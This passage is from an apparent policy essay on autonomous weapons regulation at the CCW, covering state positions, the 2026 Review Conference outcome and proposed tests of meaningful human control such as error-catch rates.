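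The ICRC's reason for the restriction is that a civilian object can become a military target for a short time. A bus carrying soldiers, for example, may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. A tank is much less likely to change status, so information about it stays reliable for longer. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using such weapons against people would not risk attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also worries that police forces and armed groups would acquire them.

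These rules are easier to check than a general demand for control, because an inspector can find out what a weapon is designed to target without judging how attentive its crew was. They would prohibit the weapon in Sparrow's thought experiment, which bombs surrendering soldiers, provided that it targets the soldiers themselves. They would not have prevented the shootdowns of the Tornado or Iran Air flight 655, because the crews believed they were firing at a missile and a fighter, respectively, and both are military by nature. Anyone persuaded by Arkin's argument that robots can take the risk of holding fire would also object that the ban rules out a machine that might be more careful than a frightened soldier. Such machines are so far only a prediction, and existing ones have difficulty recognising surrender.

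### What governments want

The adopted report is not binding, and states disagree about whether it should lead to a treaty. They mainly dispute whether existing law is enough.

Russia told the CCW meeting in September that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It called human control an important element of compliance, but thought the "specific forms and methods of such control should be left up to states". It also expects these weapons to reduce some of the harm of war.

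Turkey joined the consensus but stated that references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing international humanitarian law and do not require constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty and will not accept a duty to share source code or training data.

The United States praised the group for explaining why control and human judgment are needed to comply with IHL and how they relate to each other. It wanted several more years of technical work, including smaller groups on legal and technical issues and voluntary exchanges about how each state applies the law.

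China welcomed the report and supported developing rules further within the CCW, by consensus. In a 2022 paper, it had proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. To qualify, a weapon would need several features at once, including that nobody can stop it after launch and that it can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict them little.

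Austria insisted that humans "must always remain in control" and called for negotiations on a protocol. It said the outcome was well below its expectations because a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), also found that the report did not reflect all the progress made, but considered it a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

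Stop Killer Robots links control and accountability most closely. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered in March, argues that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control, and that users' "functional understanding" of a weapon is a key part of that control. This is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition in plainer words. The campaign's argument goes too far as a general claim, since a state can still answer for a weapon that its crew did not understand. It is more convincing when applied to the crew, whom nobody could fairly blame for a fault they could not have known about.

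The number of countries endorsing the draft as a basis for negotiations rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). But because decisions require consensus, broad support is not enough to secure an agreement. According to a report carried by ThePrint in March, the chair already expected states to miss the UN secretary-general's 2026 deadline for a binding agreement.

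The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked the mandate. The 128 member states instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an international instrument. They will decide whether it should be legally binding only after drafting it.

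Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the failure to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and Stop Killer Robots criticised the mandate as diluted and said it delays a ban on weapons that target people. The campaign had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. States could still agree on a binding instrument in 2028, but any state that opposed a treaty in November will be able to block one then.

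### How a state could show that control is real

None of the measures described in the drafts or in delegates' accounts of the report would, by itself, expose an officer who approves everything. A state that wants to show it complies could truthfully report that such an officer belongs to a responsible chain of command, has completed the training, uses a clear display, has attended a lecture on automation bias and has been named as accountable. It could report all this even if the officer had never stopped a wrong attack and probably never would.

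The measure against automation bias comes nearest, if states take "mitigate" to mean that the bias must actually fall. A United Nations transcript records that during the final week Ukraine wanted to replace "should" with "must" in the draft's clauses on bias, because it considers reducing bias part of the legal duty of precaution. The stronger wording would help only if states also agreed on what to measure.

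The most direct measure is how often reviewers reject wrong targets, compared with how often they reject right ones. Testers could measure this with the hidden errors already suggested for checking reviewers, provided they remove any missed errors before an attack. Even a small test can reveal a serious failure. If reviewers catch none of 30 hidden errors, testers can be 95 per cent confident that they would catch fewer than 10 per cent of similar errors. If they catch 24, the true rate is probably between 60 and 90 per cent. Testers would have to repeat the exercise at wartime speed, because a reviewer who performs well with ten files a day may fail with 400.

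For a supervised weapon, the equivalent is a drill in which the computer sometimes picks a friendly aircraft as a target, and testers record how often the crew stops the engagement in time. For a weapon that searches after launch, nobody may be able to intervene, so the test has to examine how well the commander understands it. Testers could describe 20 situations the weapon might meet, ask the commander what the weapon would do in each, and compare the answers with a simulation. A commander who gets many wrong does not understand the weapon well enough to satisfy tracing.

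Authority is harder to test in an exercise. The best evidence is what happened to people who refused a target, including how often superiors overruled them and whether they suffered for it. Good logs would help here too. Britain noted during the talks that "traceable", in engineering, means being able to reconstruct the data and logic behind a system's output. To check human control, a state would also need to be able to reconstruct the information and reasoning behind the person's decision.

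Governments could publish some of these results, such as catch rates, without revealing source code or training data, which Turkey refuses to share. Doing so would fit the voluntary exchanges that the United States wants. An enemy could still use the results to judge how easily a crew can be fooled, so a state may prefer to show the details only to allies or a trusted inspector. States that run their own tests would also be tempted to plant easy errors and report high scores. An outside team could choose the errors instead, based on the outdated records, false tracks and broken transponders that have led to real attacks.
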